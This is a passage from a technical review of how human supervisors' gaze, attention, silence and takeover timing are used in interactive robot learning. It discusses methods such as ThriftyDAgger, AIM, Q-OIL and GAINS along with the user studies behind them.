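2. Draw a soft spot around the point in each view, and combine the spots over a short period.
3. Add up how much of the spot falls in each patch, and scale the results so that they sum to 1. Call this distribution G.
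4. Compare G with the policy's own attention, S, and penalise the difference.

The total loss is

action error + λ × KL(G ‖ S),

where KL is the KL divergence and λ sets the weight of the gaze target. Suppose an image has three patches and 80% of the gaze falls on the first, with 10% on each of the others. If the policy gives them 20%, 40% and 40% of its attention, the divergence is 0.83. If it gives them 60%, 20% and 20%, the divergence falls to 0.09.

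The first step often fails for the cameras on the robot's wrists. The program found a reliable match for 71% of the right-wrist targets and 79% of the left-wrist ones. For the rest, it used the centre of the image as the target, regardless of where the operator had looked.

Even so, the gaze target raised average success on 18 real tasks from 48.1% to 58.6%, with 100 attempts per task and method. Success rose on every task, by 3 to 25 percentage points. On six of the tasks, Pani and colleagues also varied λ and tested substitutes for the gaze.

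| Target for the policy's attention | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Operator's gaze, λ = 0.001 | 73.5% |
| Operator's gaze, λ = 0.01 | 58.0% |
| Operator's gaze, λ = 10 | 38.0% |
| Computer estimate of what draws the eye | 67.2% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| All patches equally | 49.5% |

The centre and equal targets did worse than no target, so the benefit depends on where the target directs attention. The computer estimate gave more than half of the gain without an eye tracker. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses only synthetic gaze of this kind.

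Giving the gaze target a small weight helped, but the useful range was narrow and a large weight did harm. At λ = 0.01, the policy already did slightly worse than with no gaze target. Pani and colleagues conclude that gaze should guide the policy without overpowering what it learns from the actions. The gain was 14 points on the six tasks where they compared weights but only about 9 on the other twelve, so 9 may be a better estimate for a new task.

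One reason to keep the weight low is that people also look at things the policy doesn't need. According to *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025), demonstrators look more at cues for monitoring the controls when a device restricts their view or movements. A policy that imitated this gaze would attend to cues that only the demonstrator needed.

In another simulation test, people only watched demonstrations on a screen, and their gaze data still raised the success rate from 57.9% to 69.6%. A supervisor who watches but never touches the controls might therefore also provide useful gaze data.

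### Whether the supervisor was watching

In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) studied where people look when they watch two robots. Twelve people new to the system each watched eight minutes of recorded video of robots working in a kitchen or living room, or searching a hallway for a missing person. The screen showed three camera views of each robot. To keep participants engaged, the researchers required them to talk to the robots as they watched.

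Afterwards, the software picked 10 to 13 of the participant's gaze shifts between views from the last five minutes. It replayed each shift, and participants explained why they had left the first view and why they had gone to the second. They also marked each shift as deliberate or as a reaction to something that caught their eye.

Participants gave both kinds of explanation. One "just wanted to check how Robot 2 was doing", while another had seen a large bottle-like object and needed to verify what it was. When they ranked what had drawn their gaze, six of the twelve put the robot's behaviour first, four put visual cues first and two put the task first. Several doubted their own explanations because they now knew how the clip ended. One couldn't tell whether the replay had helped them remember or made them "fake remember". Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the answers as people's accounts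 of their gaze, not as proof of its causes.

To measure how much people differed, the researchers calculated how strongly each type of robot action drew people's gaze away from the other robot. They divided the action's share of these gaze shifts by its share of the viewing time. Precise gripper movements scored above 1, meaning they drew more than their share of shifts, while driving and standing idle scored below 1.

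They then compared participants' rankings of the actions using Kendall's W, which is 0 if people don't agree at all and 1 if their rankings are identical. W was only 0.24 across all twelve people, but between 0.54 and 0.70 among the four who watched the same kind of scene. For lower-level motions, such as turning the wrist, W was 0.14 overall. Some of the disagreement may be due to the set-up, since everyone saw a different stretch of video and some people talked constantly while others spoke only to give warnings.

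The low score for idle robots could be a problem for a learner that treats silence as approval, because a robot that has stopped may be the one that needs help. One participant reported getting bored when a robot was stuck and paying attention again once it seemed to have found something. If supervisors often do this, a policy trained on takeovers could learn to get stuck rather than fumble an object. The study can't show whether this happens, because participants could not intervene and nobody counted the errors they missed.

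#### From gaze to the weight of silence

A learning system could use a record of the supervisor's gaze to decide which steps to ignore among those where the supervisor did not intervene, but no published system appears to use gaze to weight such steps.

Korkmaz and Bıyık point out that earlier methods used rules of thumb to weight the steps where the person did not intervene, and did not model why. Their own model does not take the person's gaze as input. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) also notes that supervisors may be less attentive than learning methods assume, and that the methods do not account for this.

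The most closely related studies use gaze for other purposes. *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (2026) describes a display for someone supervising drones. The display uses simulated gaze to help estimate what the supervisor already knows, and highlights important information they have probably missed. *Adaptive automation* discusses using eye movements to decide whether the driver or the automation should control a car. The automation could take over when a driver looks away from the road, or it could hand control back to a driver who neglects to supervise it.

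Zhou and colleagues warn that an employer could use recordings of a supervisor's gaze for workplace surveillance, and recommend deleting them after the calibration session.

### Looking without noticing

Even a perfect gaze record would show only where the eyes pointed. *The 'Saw but Forgot' error* examined 16 cases in which drivers at a junction failed to report an approaching motorcycle. In 11, the driver had looked straight at it. These drivers had looked at the missed motorcycle about as often and for about as long as at one they did report, so the length of the look would not have revealed the miss. With so few cases, though, a modest difference could have gone undetected. As the paper's title suggests, some drivers may have seen the motorcycle and then forgotten it.

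In *Using virtual reality to induce multi-trial inattentional blindness*, people whose attention was on another task looked at images for an average of 1.37 seconds and still reported not having seen them. In *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014) found a similar failure in security monitoring. They asked 84 infantry personnel and 87 civilians to watch camera footage, and 66% missed a conspicuous event in the area they were attending to. The figure was 79% when the event was unrelated to their task. A supervisor watching a gripper for a bad grasp could similarly miss the arm's elbow pushing a cup off the table.

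Gaze can also fail to reveal that someone will react late. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared people driving a simulator with people supervising its automation. The supervisors generally looked at hazards as soon as the drivers did, but acted on them significantly later.

In *Six ways of failing to see*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) argue that such misses have several distinct causes. A gaze record does not show which of them occurred, or whether any did, so it is better evidence of inattention than of attention. Someone facing away almost certainly missed a one-centimetre slide of the robot arm, but someone facing the arm may have missed it too. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, an attentive teacher's silence left a 1.3% chance that an action was bad. If the teacher was not paying attention for 30% of the time they spent looking at the robot,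 the chance would be about 8%.

### Calling the person only when needed

Robot-gated systems require less of a person's attention, which avoids the problem of measuring it. The person can do something else until the system signals for help, so the system has to detect when it needs help.

Hoque and colleagues' ThriftyDAgger calls the person when the robot's situation is unfamiliar or risky. Like HG-DAgger, it measures unfamiliarity by the disagreement within an ensemble of networks. This measure can miss difficult situations that the robot has often encountered, such as when a ring jams against the side of the peg it should slide over. The program therefore trains another network to predict the probability that the policy will complete the task from the current state, slightly discounted for delay. The risk is 1 minus this prediction.

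The user sets a budget for interventions, such as 1% of steps. The program sets both thresholds so that only 1% of the states the policy has visited so far exceed each one. It uses a stricter test for handing control back. The person's action has to be close to what the policy would have done, and the risk has to be below the median. Interventions therefore last longer but happen less often.

Hoque and colleagues prefer this because they define the burden on the person as

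number of switches × (delay per switch + actions per intervention).

In the first test, a human expert used a keyboard to help a simulated arm put a ring over a peg. The trained policy then succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. The last two are older methods that call the person when they predict that the policy's action will differ too much from the person's.

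The comparison with HG-DAgger does not isolate the effect of when the robot calls for help, because ThriftyDAgger's policy also had more data to learn from. ThriftyDAgger collected about 4,150 corrective actions during training, while HG-DAgger collected about 1,700. By the formula above, using averages from successful training runs, ThriftyDAgger burdens the person less than SafeDAgger only if each switch counts as more than about eight steps. The formula also leaves out time spent watching, which is the main burden of HG-DAgger.

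When a real surgical robot threaded a cable around four pegs, policies trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and those trained with HG-DAgger in 10 of 15. The difference is too small to show which method is better.

#### Three robots and a card game

Hoque and colleagues also tested divided attention directly. Ten people aged 18 to 37 supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. With the robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots throughout, without the game.

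| Method | Tasks completed | Interventions | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | no game |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 33.0 |

The robots completed nearly twice as many tasks when people played cards until ThriftyDAgger called them as when the same people only watched. Participants found it hard to keep track of three robots at once. But SafeDAgger interrupted them so often that they became frustrated and did worse at the card game, and the robots did worse too.

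Each condition lasted only 10 to 13 minutes, so the study provides little evidence of how people would cope over a shift. It also measured how much work the robots finished, but not how good a policy the corrections would have produced.

#### Learning when a person would step in

Cai and colleagues designed their Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) to imitate a supervisor's own decisions to intervene. The expert watches the first two runs and takes over as in HG-DAgger. A network learns from these takeovers to score each action. The expert's actions get a score of −1, and the policy's action in the same state gets +1 if it differs from the expert's by more than a set amount. Training also passes these scores back to the steps that led up to them, so the system can call the expert before the error happens. Without this part of the training, the success rate in a driving simulator fell from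 82% to 57%.

The system calls the expert when an action's score is above the 95th percentile for states the policy has visited. As the policy becomes more like the expert, fewer of its actions receive a +1 and the system calls less often. In a simple driving test, AIM called for help only near traffic cones and a roadblock, while ThriftyDAgger also did so on stretches of road that the car had often driven.

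Cai and colleagues compared the methods after 2,000 steps of expert involvement. In the driving simulator, AIM succeeded 82% of the time, HG-DAgger 61% and ThriftyDAgger 58%. In a grid world with doors to open, the figures were 63%, 20% and 42%. Involvement included every step the expert watched for HG-DAgger, but only the steps where the expert acted for AIM and ThriftyDAgger. HG-DAgger's driving policy therefore learned from about 900 expert actions and AIM's from about 1,900. The comparison is fair if watching is as tiring as steering, but it doesn't show that each correction was more useful with AIM than with HG-DAgger.

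The expert in all these tests was a neural network. Cai and colleagues state that they did no user study and assume the expert acts optimally. Their results therefore show that AIM queries a neural network for help at useful moments, but not that it reduces a person's effort or suits someone busy with another task.

### Called in cold

A program can respond correctly in the first step after a call, but a person who has been playing cards must first work out what the robot is doing and what has gone wrong, which a supervisor who has watched the whole run already knows. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* argues that drivers also need time to regain awareness of the situation, and that a sudden failure of the automation may not allow it. They need this time in addition to the seconds it takes to resume control even after a warning. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues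 (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, argue that someone who takes over a vehicle from a distance understands the situation differently from a driver inside it, and call for training and equipment designed for that job.

ThriftyDAgger's tests largely avoided the problem. When the person was in control, the ring simulation paused until they pressed a key, so they could take as long as they liked to look round. Pausing is often possible for a robot arm but not for a car in traffic. Without the pause, the person's first actions might be guesses. ThriftyDAgger and AIM would both store these as correct answers, because they train on every action the person takes after a call.

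Several robots can also call for help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates, from measurements of a single robot, that one operator supervising ten robots would spend 8.5% to 30.8% of the time intervening, depending on the task. According to the paper, however, such averages don't limit how many robots call at once. If each robot needed help 3.1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more would need it at the same moment about 4% of the time. Robots that share a policy may well fail together more often than that, for instance when the lighting changes.

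Some teams both watch the robots and use calls for help. In *HELP* (2026), a floor operator stands near the robots, resets them and watches for trouble, while a teleoperator concentrates on steering. Either the floor operator or a predictive model can call the teleoperator. The teleoperator may still be called without knowing what led up to the problem, but the floor operator has seen it and could explain.

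If the person is looking at playing cards between the robot's calls for help, their silence is not evidence about the policy. ThriftyDAgger trains the policy only on the person's actions and uses the robot's own steps to estimate risk, so it does not treat silence as approval. An alert that the person can decline would give a learner more information. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people supervised a real four-legged robot as it explored outdoors, while also checking the objects it had detected. When an alert appeared, they decided whether the robot needed help. A decision not to help at least shows that the person received the alert, although a busy person may dismiss it without looking at the robot.

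## Studies of people correcting robots as they learn

To check the formula for takeovers in Q-OIL (Q-Optimistic Intervention Learning), Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded when people took over from a robot and compared those moments with the ones when they let it continue. Eight people who knew how to steer a robot remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks, giving 24 training runs with about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 time steps in total. Participants watched the arm from two camera angles and could take over with a 3D mouse at any moment. The arm learned throughout by reinforcement learning, partly from their corrections.

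### Takeovers after a loss of progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a separate reference policy for each task and used its value functions to measure how well the arm was doing at each moment. V*(s) is the expected reward from state s onwards under the reference policy, and Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in that state. The only reward was 1 for finishing, discounted by 1% for each step of delay, so a state d steps from the finish had a value of about 0.99ᵈ.

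RLIF's rule predicts a takeover when the robot's action has a clearly lower value than the best one. But in the recordings, the ratio between these two values was nearly the same at takeovers as at other moments. For every participant and every task, takeovers tended to come after V* had levelled off or dropped for a while. One reason may be that single actions have little effect on this time scale. Wasting one step lowers the value by 1%, while wasting thirty in a row lowers it by 26%.

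Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a rule for simulated teachers, which they call the progress-aware model:

P(takeover) = α if V*(now) − V*(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise.

They set α and β from how often people had intervened. They tried many combinations of the window k and the threshold δ, and kept the pair that best predicted the recorded takeovers. This pair, nine steps and −0.158, was used for all people and tasks.

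Because this threshold is negative, an arm that merely stands still does not meet the condition. Its value has to fall, for example from 0.60 to below 0.44, which amounts to a setback of about 30 steps. The fitted rule therefore describes a dropped object better than the "stalled progress" in the paper's own summary. (Errors in the estimated values may have contributed to this, since a threshold of zero would react to every small dip in the estimate.)

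The table shows how well three rules predicted takeovers in data that had not been used for fitting.

| Rule | Predicted takeovers that happened | Actual takeovers that it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Progress over nine steps | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Value of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The last row implies that people took over at about 8.4% of the moments tested. From these figures, they took over at 17.5% of the moments the progress rule picked out and at about 4.6% of the others. A takeover was nearly four times as likely when progress was lost, but more than four in five of the takeovers the rule predicted did not happen. The model leaves out most of what determines when a person takes over.

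The instructions may also have shaped the result. According to the paper, participants took over when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers told them to do this, it is less surprising that takeovers followed poor progress.

### Corrections that often don't help

The same value functions can rate the corrections. An action that leads to success in n steps has a value of about 0.99ⁿ, so n can be calculated from the value. Teegavarapu and colleagues divided the number of steps remaining after an action by the number remaining after the best action in the same state, so the best action scores 1. Actions in complete human demonstrations averaged 1.91, and actions during takeovers averaged 3.16.

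The person's action was worth more than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of cases, depending on the participant. In 30.1% of takeovers, the arm ended up further from success than when the person took control.

These figures probably understate somewhat how well people did. People take over after things have already gone wrong, so they start from a harder position than at the beginning of a demonstration. The value functions are also most reliable for the kinds of movement the reference policy had used, so they may underrate a good strategy that the policy never used.

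People did often use a different strategy from the robot's final policy. In the states where they had intervened, the final policy preferred other actions, which had estimated values at least as high. Yet both the people and the final policies succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. For example, an arm can pick up an object from the left or the right, and a supervisor who can't see which the policy is learning may pull it towards the other. A policy that copies the supervisor exactly then has to reconcile two incompatible grasps. So even an attentive and competent teacher can give corrections that a learner shouldn't copy exactly.

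### Do simulated teachers favour the same methods as people?

*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that results with simulated teachers can differ from results with people, and calls for research into what makes human feedback different. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* (2020), however, learners taught by a program did not differ significantly from learners taught by 11 people (p = 0.40). With so few people, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

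Teegavarapu and colleagues tested whether learning methods rank in the same order with a simulated teacher as with real users. Four participants supervised six methods on two of the simulated tasks, for a total of 48 runs. The researchers then repeated the comparison with three simulated teachers, one for each of the three rules in the table above. The simulated teachers' corrections came from a partly trained policy that succeeded 50% to 70% of the time, because human corrections are also imperfect.

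They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. The progress-based teacher produced exactly the same order as the participants, so ρ was 1.0. The other two agreed less well. The teacher that judged single actions favoured HG-DAgger, for instance, which did less well with real people.

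Six methods can come in 720 different orders, so a perfect match is unlikely to be pure luck. The evidence is still thinner than a correlation of 1.0 suggests:

- Two of the six methods were versions of Q-OIL itself.
- With real people, RLIF and another reinforcement-learning method both failed to learn in the time available, so it may not mean much which of them came last.
- Four participants are few enough that the human ranking might change if someone repeated the study.
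- The researchers had fitted the rule to people doing similar tasks in the same simulator, and a slower robot or a longer task might need a different window.

A simulated teacher can also rank methods correctly without intervening at the right moments, as the low precision of the progress rule shows. The result is a good reason to prefer this teacher to the other two for comparing methods on similar tasks, but it does not establish the teacher as a general model of supervisors.

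### Rewarding the correction but not the mistake before it

Human corrections are poor but not useless, so Q-OIL treats them as hints about what to try. The robot learns from the task's own reward plus a small bonus for each step under human control. But reinforcement learning passes rewards back to earlier steps, so the bonus could teach the robot to make mistakes that lead to a takeover. For example, if a takeover lasts ten steps, with a bonus of 0.1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the mistake that led to it would receive a credit of about 0.95, almost as much as finishing the task.

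Q-OIL avoids this with two critics, which are networks that estimate action values. Each critic learns to match a target:

- task critic: task reward + γ × task critic's value of the next step
- optimistic critic: task reward + bonus + γ × task critic's value of the next step

Both critics estimate future reward using the task critic, which is trained without bonuses, so in the example each corrected step gains 0.1 and the mistake gains nothing. The policy is trained to choose actions that the optimistic critic scores highly and, with a small weight, to imitate the corrections. As takeovers become rarer, bonuses make up a smaller share of the data and the two critics' estimates converge.

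Teegavarapu and colleagues illustrated the problem with a 20-by-20 grid and a teacher who made mistakes. With a single critic, the learner overestimated the value of almost every square it had visited and got stuck, but with two critics it found the goal. In the simulated arm tasks, the method worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but a version with one critic got worse as the bonus grew.

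With the four participants, Q-OIL had the highest success rate on both tasks and needed fewer interventions than the other methods. It was also tested on a real robot arm, which had to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg, with one person supervising all the runs. There, it raised success by 10% to 50% and cut human effort by almost 30%.

The last tests used a two-armed robot with a pretrained vision-language-action model. After training with Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, compared with none after training with the same method without the bonus. Training on the backpack task took 17 takeovers with the bonus and 36 without. The robot also poured coffee beans from a test tube in seven of ten attempts, compared with three of ten without the bonus, a difference that could be due to chance.

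HG-DAgger did about as well as Q-OIL when the simulated teacher's corrections were perfect. Q-OIL's lead was largest when the corrections were worst, so its advantage in practice depends on real supervisors being as imperfect as the eight participants. Q-OIL also needs a way to tell when the task has succeeded.

### One video, several takeover moments

In *GAINS*, by Zhang and colleagues, two operators watched 100 videos of a pretrained robot policy failing at 52 tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would take over, and the marked moment often changed between viewings. For the less consistent operator, 13% of marks moved by more than 3.3 seconds and another 39% moved by 0.7 to 1.7 seconds.

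For a robot that receives 20 commands a second, a shift of 0.7 to 1.7 seconds covers 13 to 33 commands. A method that labels every step before a takeover as good or bad would label those commands differently depending on which viewing it used. Some of the shift may be learning rather than inconsistency, since a person who has seen a robot drop a cup may mark an earlier moment the next time. There were also only two operators, and they were not steering a robot and had nothing at stake.

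#### Learning a distribution of returns

If a person interrupts a movement only some of the time, the same action can lead to very different total rewards, or returns. GAINS learns how these returns are distributed, while an ordinary critic learns only their average.

Its reward scheme gives 10 for success and −1 for the step before a takeover. In an invented example, an arm can push a box quickly or slowly. A slow push always succeeds, but the delay reduces the return to 6. A quick push returns 9 if the operator lets it finish. In a quarter of quick pushes, the operator steps in, the attempt runs out of time and the return is −1.

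| | Possible returns | Average | Average of the worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow push | always 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Quick push | 9 (75%) or −1 (25%) | 6.5 | 4 |

A robot chooses the quick push if it compares average outcomes, but if it compares only the worst half of the outcomes, it chooses the slow push, which never alarms the operator.

GAINS represents the distribution with 25 quantiles. The 10% quantile, for example, is the return that one outcome in ten falls below. To learn it, the program weights errors by 0.9 when the outcome is below the estimate and by 0.1 when it is above, so the weighted errors balance when one outcome in ten is below. Two critics each estimate all 25 quantiles, and the program drops the two highest of the 50 values from its training targets because such estimates tend to be too high.

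Before each action, the program draws several candidate actions from the policy and executes the one with the best average over the bottom 50% or 70% of its possible outcomes, depending on the task. More extreme settings did worse in tests on two of the tasks. At 90% the robot took too many risks, and at 10% it was so cautious that it learned slowly.

The distribution doesn't show why outcomes vary. A slippery box can spread the returns as much as an inconsistent operator can. Zhang and colleagues also don't try to estimate the operator's delay. GAINS therefore offers some protection against inconsistent timing but doesn't measure it.

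#### Simulated and real results

In four simulated tasks, human operators decided when to take over, but a trained program supplied the corrections, which removed differences in steering skill. On the box-arranging task, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time, beating RLIF by 44% and beating a method that used the corrections but not their timing by 67%. On the two easiest tasks, a method that mostly imitates the better of the recorded actions did about as well as GAINS, probably because the program's corrections were so reliable.

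Zhang and colleagues added a reward for success to RLIF to make the comparison fair. They also ran the original version in one task. It kept pace for the first 3,000 steps, then got much worse as it learned mainly to avoid takeovers. The lunar lander that stayed off the ground failed in the same way.

On two real robots, one picking up a spoon and one inserting a USB plug, GAINS succeeded more than 90% of the time after 35 to 60 minutes of training. It also finished faster than the people who had demonstrated the tasks. RLIF did poorly on the USB plug. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the operators took over late or at the wrong moments because their view was blocked.

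It is less clear how much of the gain came from coping with inconsistent people. When the researchers removed the cautious choice of actions from the box task, success fell by 13.4% and safety violations rose by 28 on average over the training. Success fell by 30.7% when they undid a change to the loss function that gives rare successes a larger effect on learning. That change has little to do with the operator. They did not compare a consistent operator with an inconsistent one. The experiments show that GAINS works with human timing, but they don't show why.

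### Judging a learner by its past

People's standards can also shift with the learner's behaviour. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (lavish praise).

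The dog followed a fixed script. For one group it first walked straight through the green squares twice, for another it twice took a safe detour, and for a third it twice took the best route. On the third walk, every dog took the detour. The first step of that walk was therefore identical for everyone, but the average ratings were

- +9.8 after bad behaviour
- −18.3 after the same detour
- −10.8 after the best behaviour.

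MacGlashan and colleagues explain this with the advantage function,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the value of what the learner usually does in that state. If crossing the green squares is worth 2, the detour 6 and the best route 8, the detour has an advantage of +4 for the first dog, 0 for the second and −2 for the third. The formula correctly predicts praise for the first dog and punishment for the third. But it predicts neutral feedback for the second dog, which got the harshest average rating, although the difference between the second and third groups was not significant. The experiment thus gives good evidence that feedback depends on past behaviour, and weaker evidence for this particular formula.

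The finding is a problem for TAMER and Advise, which assume that the same action in the same state deserves the same feedback throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues' alternative, COACH, uses each piece of feedback to raise or lower the probability of the recent action. If the trainer gives no feedback, the policy doesn't change. One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned only the three simplest and tended to forget what it had learned earlier.

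If people give feedback on improvement, they will give less of it as the learner stops improving. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback over time, but MacGlashan and colleagues point out that tiredness could explain this equally well. They therefore designed an experiment to examine whether feedback was positive or negative instead of how often people gave it.

#### Stricter with the better robot

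*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* found a similar shift in takeovers with a physical robot arm. Sixty people each watched the arm place 64 coloured shapes into matching holes, and could grab it and guide it elsewhere. The arm headed for the right place in 75% of trials for half of them and in 25% for the other half. Participants believed that the arm was learning from them and that they would earn more for each success, but its movements were fixed in advance.

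| | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |

People also corrected the good robot earlier, by about 0.8 seconds when it moved along short, efficient paths. The researchers had expected people to trust the good robot and overlook its mistakes. They suggest that people expect more of a robot that usually succeeds and give a poor one the "benefit of the doubt".

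This also conflicts with the laboratory experiment with moving dots, where people missed more targets when targets were rare. But the good robot still failed in a quarter of trials, while only 6% of dots were targets in the rare condition, and each placement was a distinct event with money at stake. Both results could be right if people are strict with a fairly good robot but stop paying attention to a nearly perfect one.

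The difference affects how much a learner can infer from a person's silence. The rates in the table imply that about 26% of the placements people left alone would have failed with the poor robot, compared with about 1% with the good one. The paper itself reports 4.1% for the poor robot and 7.1% for the good one, which is hard to reconcile with its miss rates. If the miss rates are right, a program that gives silence the same weight throughout training would rely on it far too much in the early rounds, when the robot is still poor.

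### What the moment of a correction reveals

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses 3,585 corrections from 120 people on the same shape-sorting task. It examines which features of the arm's movement prompt a correction, and whether the correction's timing helps a robot guess where the person wants it to go.

For the first question, they trained a neural network on seven features of the movement, such as how directly the arm was heading for the hole, how steadily it moved and how far it had to go. At each time step, the network estimated the probability that the person had already stepped in. It predicted corrections better than a second network that received only one feature, a measure of efficiency based on the Boltzmann rule.

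The comparison of the two networks shows that people respond to more than efficiency. Wang and colleagues conclude that people respond to the movement so far and not only to the current state. This may well be true, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because both networks received the history of the movement.

Predictions improved when the researchers removed the distance to the correct hole. This doesn't necessarily contradict Q-OIL, where progress towards the goal mattered most, because progress is the change in distance rather than the distance itself. The arm in the sorting task also kept moving towards some target, right or wrong, so its direction was probably a better warning than its speed.

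#### Guessing the goal

To answer the second question, the program considered possible goals at every centimetre of an area of 40 by 60 centimetres. It scored each one by

P(goal) ∝ P(timing | goal)^0.8 × P(place | goal)^0.2,

where "place" covers where the person grasped the gripper and which way they first pushed it. Suppose the push fits a red hole slightly better than a blue one, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The arm was on a path that someone who wanted the red hole would have tolerated for longer, so the probability of a correction at this moment is 0.1 for red and 0.3 for blue. The formula then gives blue a probability of 69%, although the push alone pointed to red.

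Timing improved the program's guess at the start of a correction, before the person had moved the arm far, but only when the researchers left out corrections in the last tenth of the movement. With those included, the program did better without timing, since people who step in at the last moment usually grab the arm close to the hole. Timing also gave no benefit once the person had let go, because people generally released the gripper almost exactly where they wanted it.

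Timing was therefore useful only between the grasp and the release, and mainly for earlier corrections. Only 6.5% of corrections came in the first 70% of the movement. A robot could use timing to help a person finish a correction, but timing would have added little on this task for a method like HG-DAgger, which trains after the correction is complete. Wang and colleagues think it might add more on tasks where the final position doesn't reveal the goal.

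### The disagreement with MILE

MILE's formula uses only the current state, yet it predicted takeovers better than its competitors in Korkmaz and Bıyık's own user study. This is odd if takeovers depend on recent progress, though the two studies differed in several ways.

| | MILE | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 8 |
| Task | Real arm, one block and a tight hole | Simulated arm, three tasks |
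| Input to the rule | Current state, stacked with the three steps before it | Change in value over nine steps |
| Competing predictors | "Never intervenes"; a neural network without a model of the person | Random takeovers; the value of the current action |
| Takeover rate | 30–40% | About 8% in the prediction test |

Q-OIL and MILE did not test each other's rules. The rule that lost in Q-OIL came from RLIF and depends on the action the robot is about to take. MILE's formula uses what the person expects the robot to do, which people can learn by watching it for a few seconds. A person who has just seen an arm fail to make progress will probably expect it to keep failing. Recent progress could therefore influence takeovers by changing what the person expects, even though the formula has no term for progress.

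MILE's networks also received the three preceding time steps along with the current one, which is enough to show whether the arm is moving. In the block task, even a single image may show a lack of progress, for instance when the block is resting on the rim of the hole, but a grasping task offers fewer such signs.

The takeover rates may not measure the same thing either. In the Q-OIL recordings, people were in control for about a fifth of the time steps, so the 8% in the prediction test probably includes only some of those steps, such as the start of each takeover. If MILE's rate includes every step under human control, part of its task was to recognise that a takeover was still going on, which is easier than predicting when one will begin.

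The results are compatible. MILE's formula beat two predictors that did not model the person, and the progress rule beat one based on single actions. Korkmaz and Bıyık expected their formula to miss people who wait for a recoverable failure, a pattern that a rule using a longer history should capture. Fitting both rules to the same takeovers would show how much the longer history improves predictions.

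### Distracted or waiting

It is impossible to tell from any of these studies whether a late takeover came from distraction or from waiting to see if the robot would recover. The Q-OIL recordings are the same whether a supervisor patiently watches nine bad steps or looks up from a phone after them. Either behavior would produce the link between poor progress and takeovers. Zhu and colleagues saw both causes in their driving study, but they asked the experts only how late they had been, not why.

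The best evidence that some people choose to wait before intervening comes from *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, because it showed everyone the same recordings and asked for their reasons. Its 27 participants watched a robot explore four simulated tunnels and could help it once in each. Novices intervened earliest and cited obvious signs, such as a robot stuck near a wall. More experienced participants waited until close to the points where the study's designers had arranged for the robot to fail, and some explained that they were giving the robot time.

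This suggests that a late takeover can be a sign of expertise. But the most experienced group had only five people, and the rule of one intervention per tunnel gave everyone a reason to wait until they were sure. People may also be more willing to say they were being patient than that they had stopped watching, and the study did not track their eyes.

Participants in the shape-sorting study missed more of the arm's failures in the first half of the session than in the second, perhaps because they needed time to learn what a failure looked like. This is weak evidence against fading attention, since a vigilance decrement would have caused more misses in the second half. The session lasted about an hour and kept participants physically busy, so we can infer little from it about a long shift in front of a screen.

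Instructions are another possible cause of silence. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of takeovers strongly affected how well some methods learned, so its researchers wrote a procedure for their operators:

1. Take over completely for the first three to five attempts and finish the task each time.
2. After that, if the robot goes badly astray, leave it alone until the attempt times out.
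3. If it fails five times in a row, demonstrate the whole task once more.

The purpose is to let the robot explore. An operator who follows the second step is silent when the robot is performing worst, so a program that treated silence as approval would mistake that behavior for good behavior, even if the operator was watching closely. The researchers concede that strictly following the procedure is impractical for people, so even with a written rule, it is unclear what a given silence meant.

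## Observations of data collection and supervision outside the laboratory

Companies that train robots employ people to steer the robots for whole shifts, and drivers supervise partly automated cars on every journey. Observations in these settings show how people behave when the work is routine. However, they rarely include a control group, companies and news outlets choose what to publish, and hardly anyone records whether the person steering or supervising was paying attention.

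### Detours that policies copy

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) draws on records of 207,030 hours of robot data collection, hosted by the robot maker AgiBot. The team used the records mainly to identify the kinds of task operators were doing, and ran much smaller experiments to find out what makes a demonstration good.

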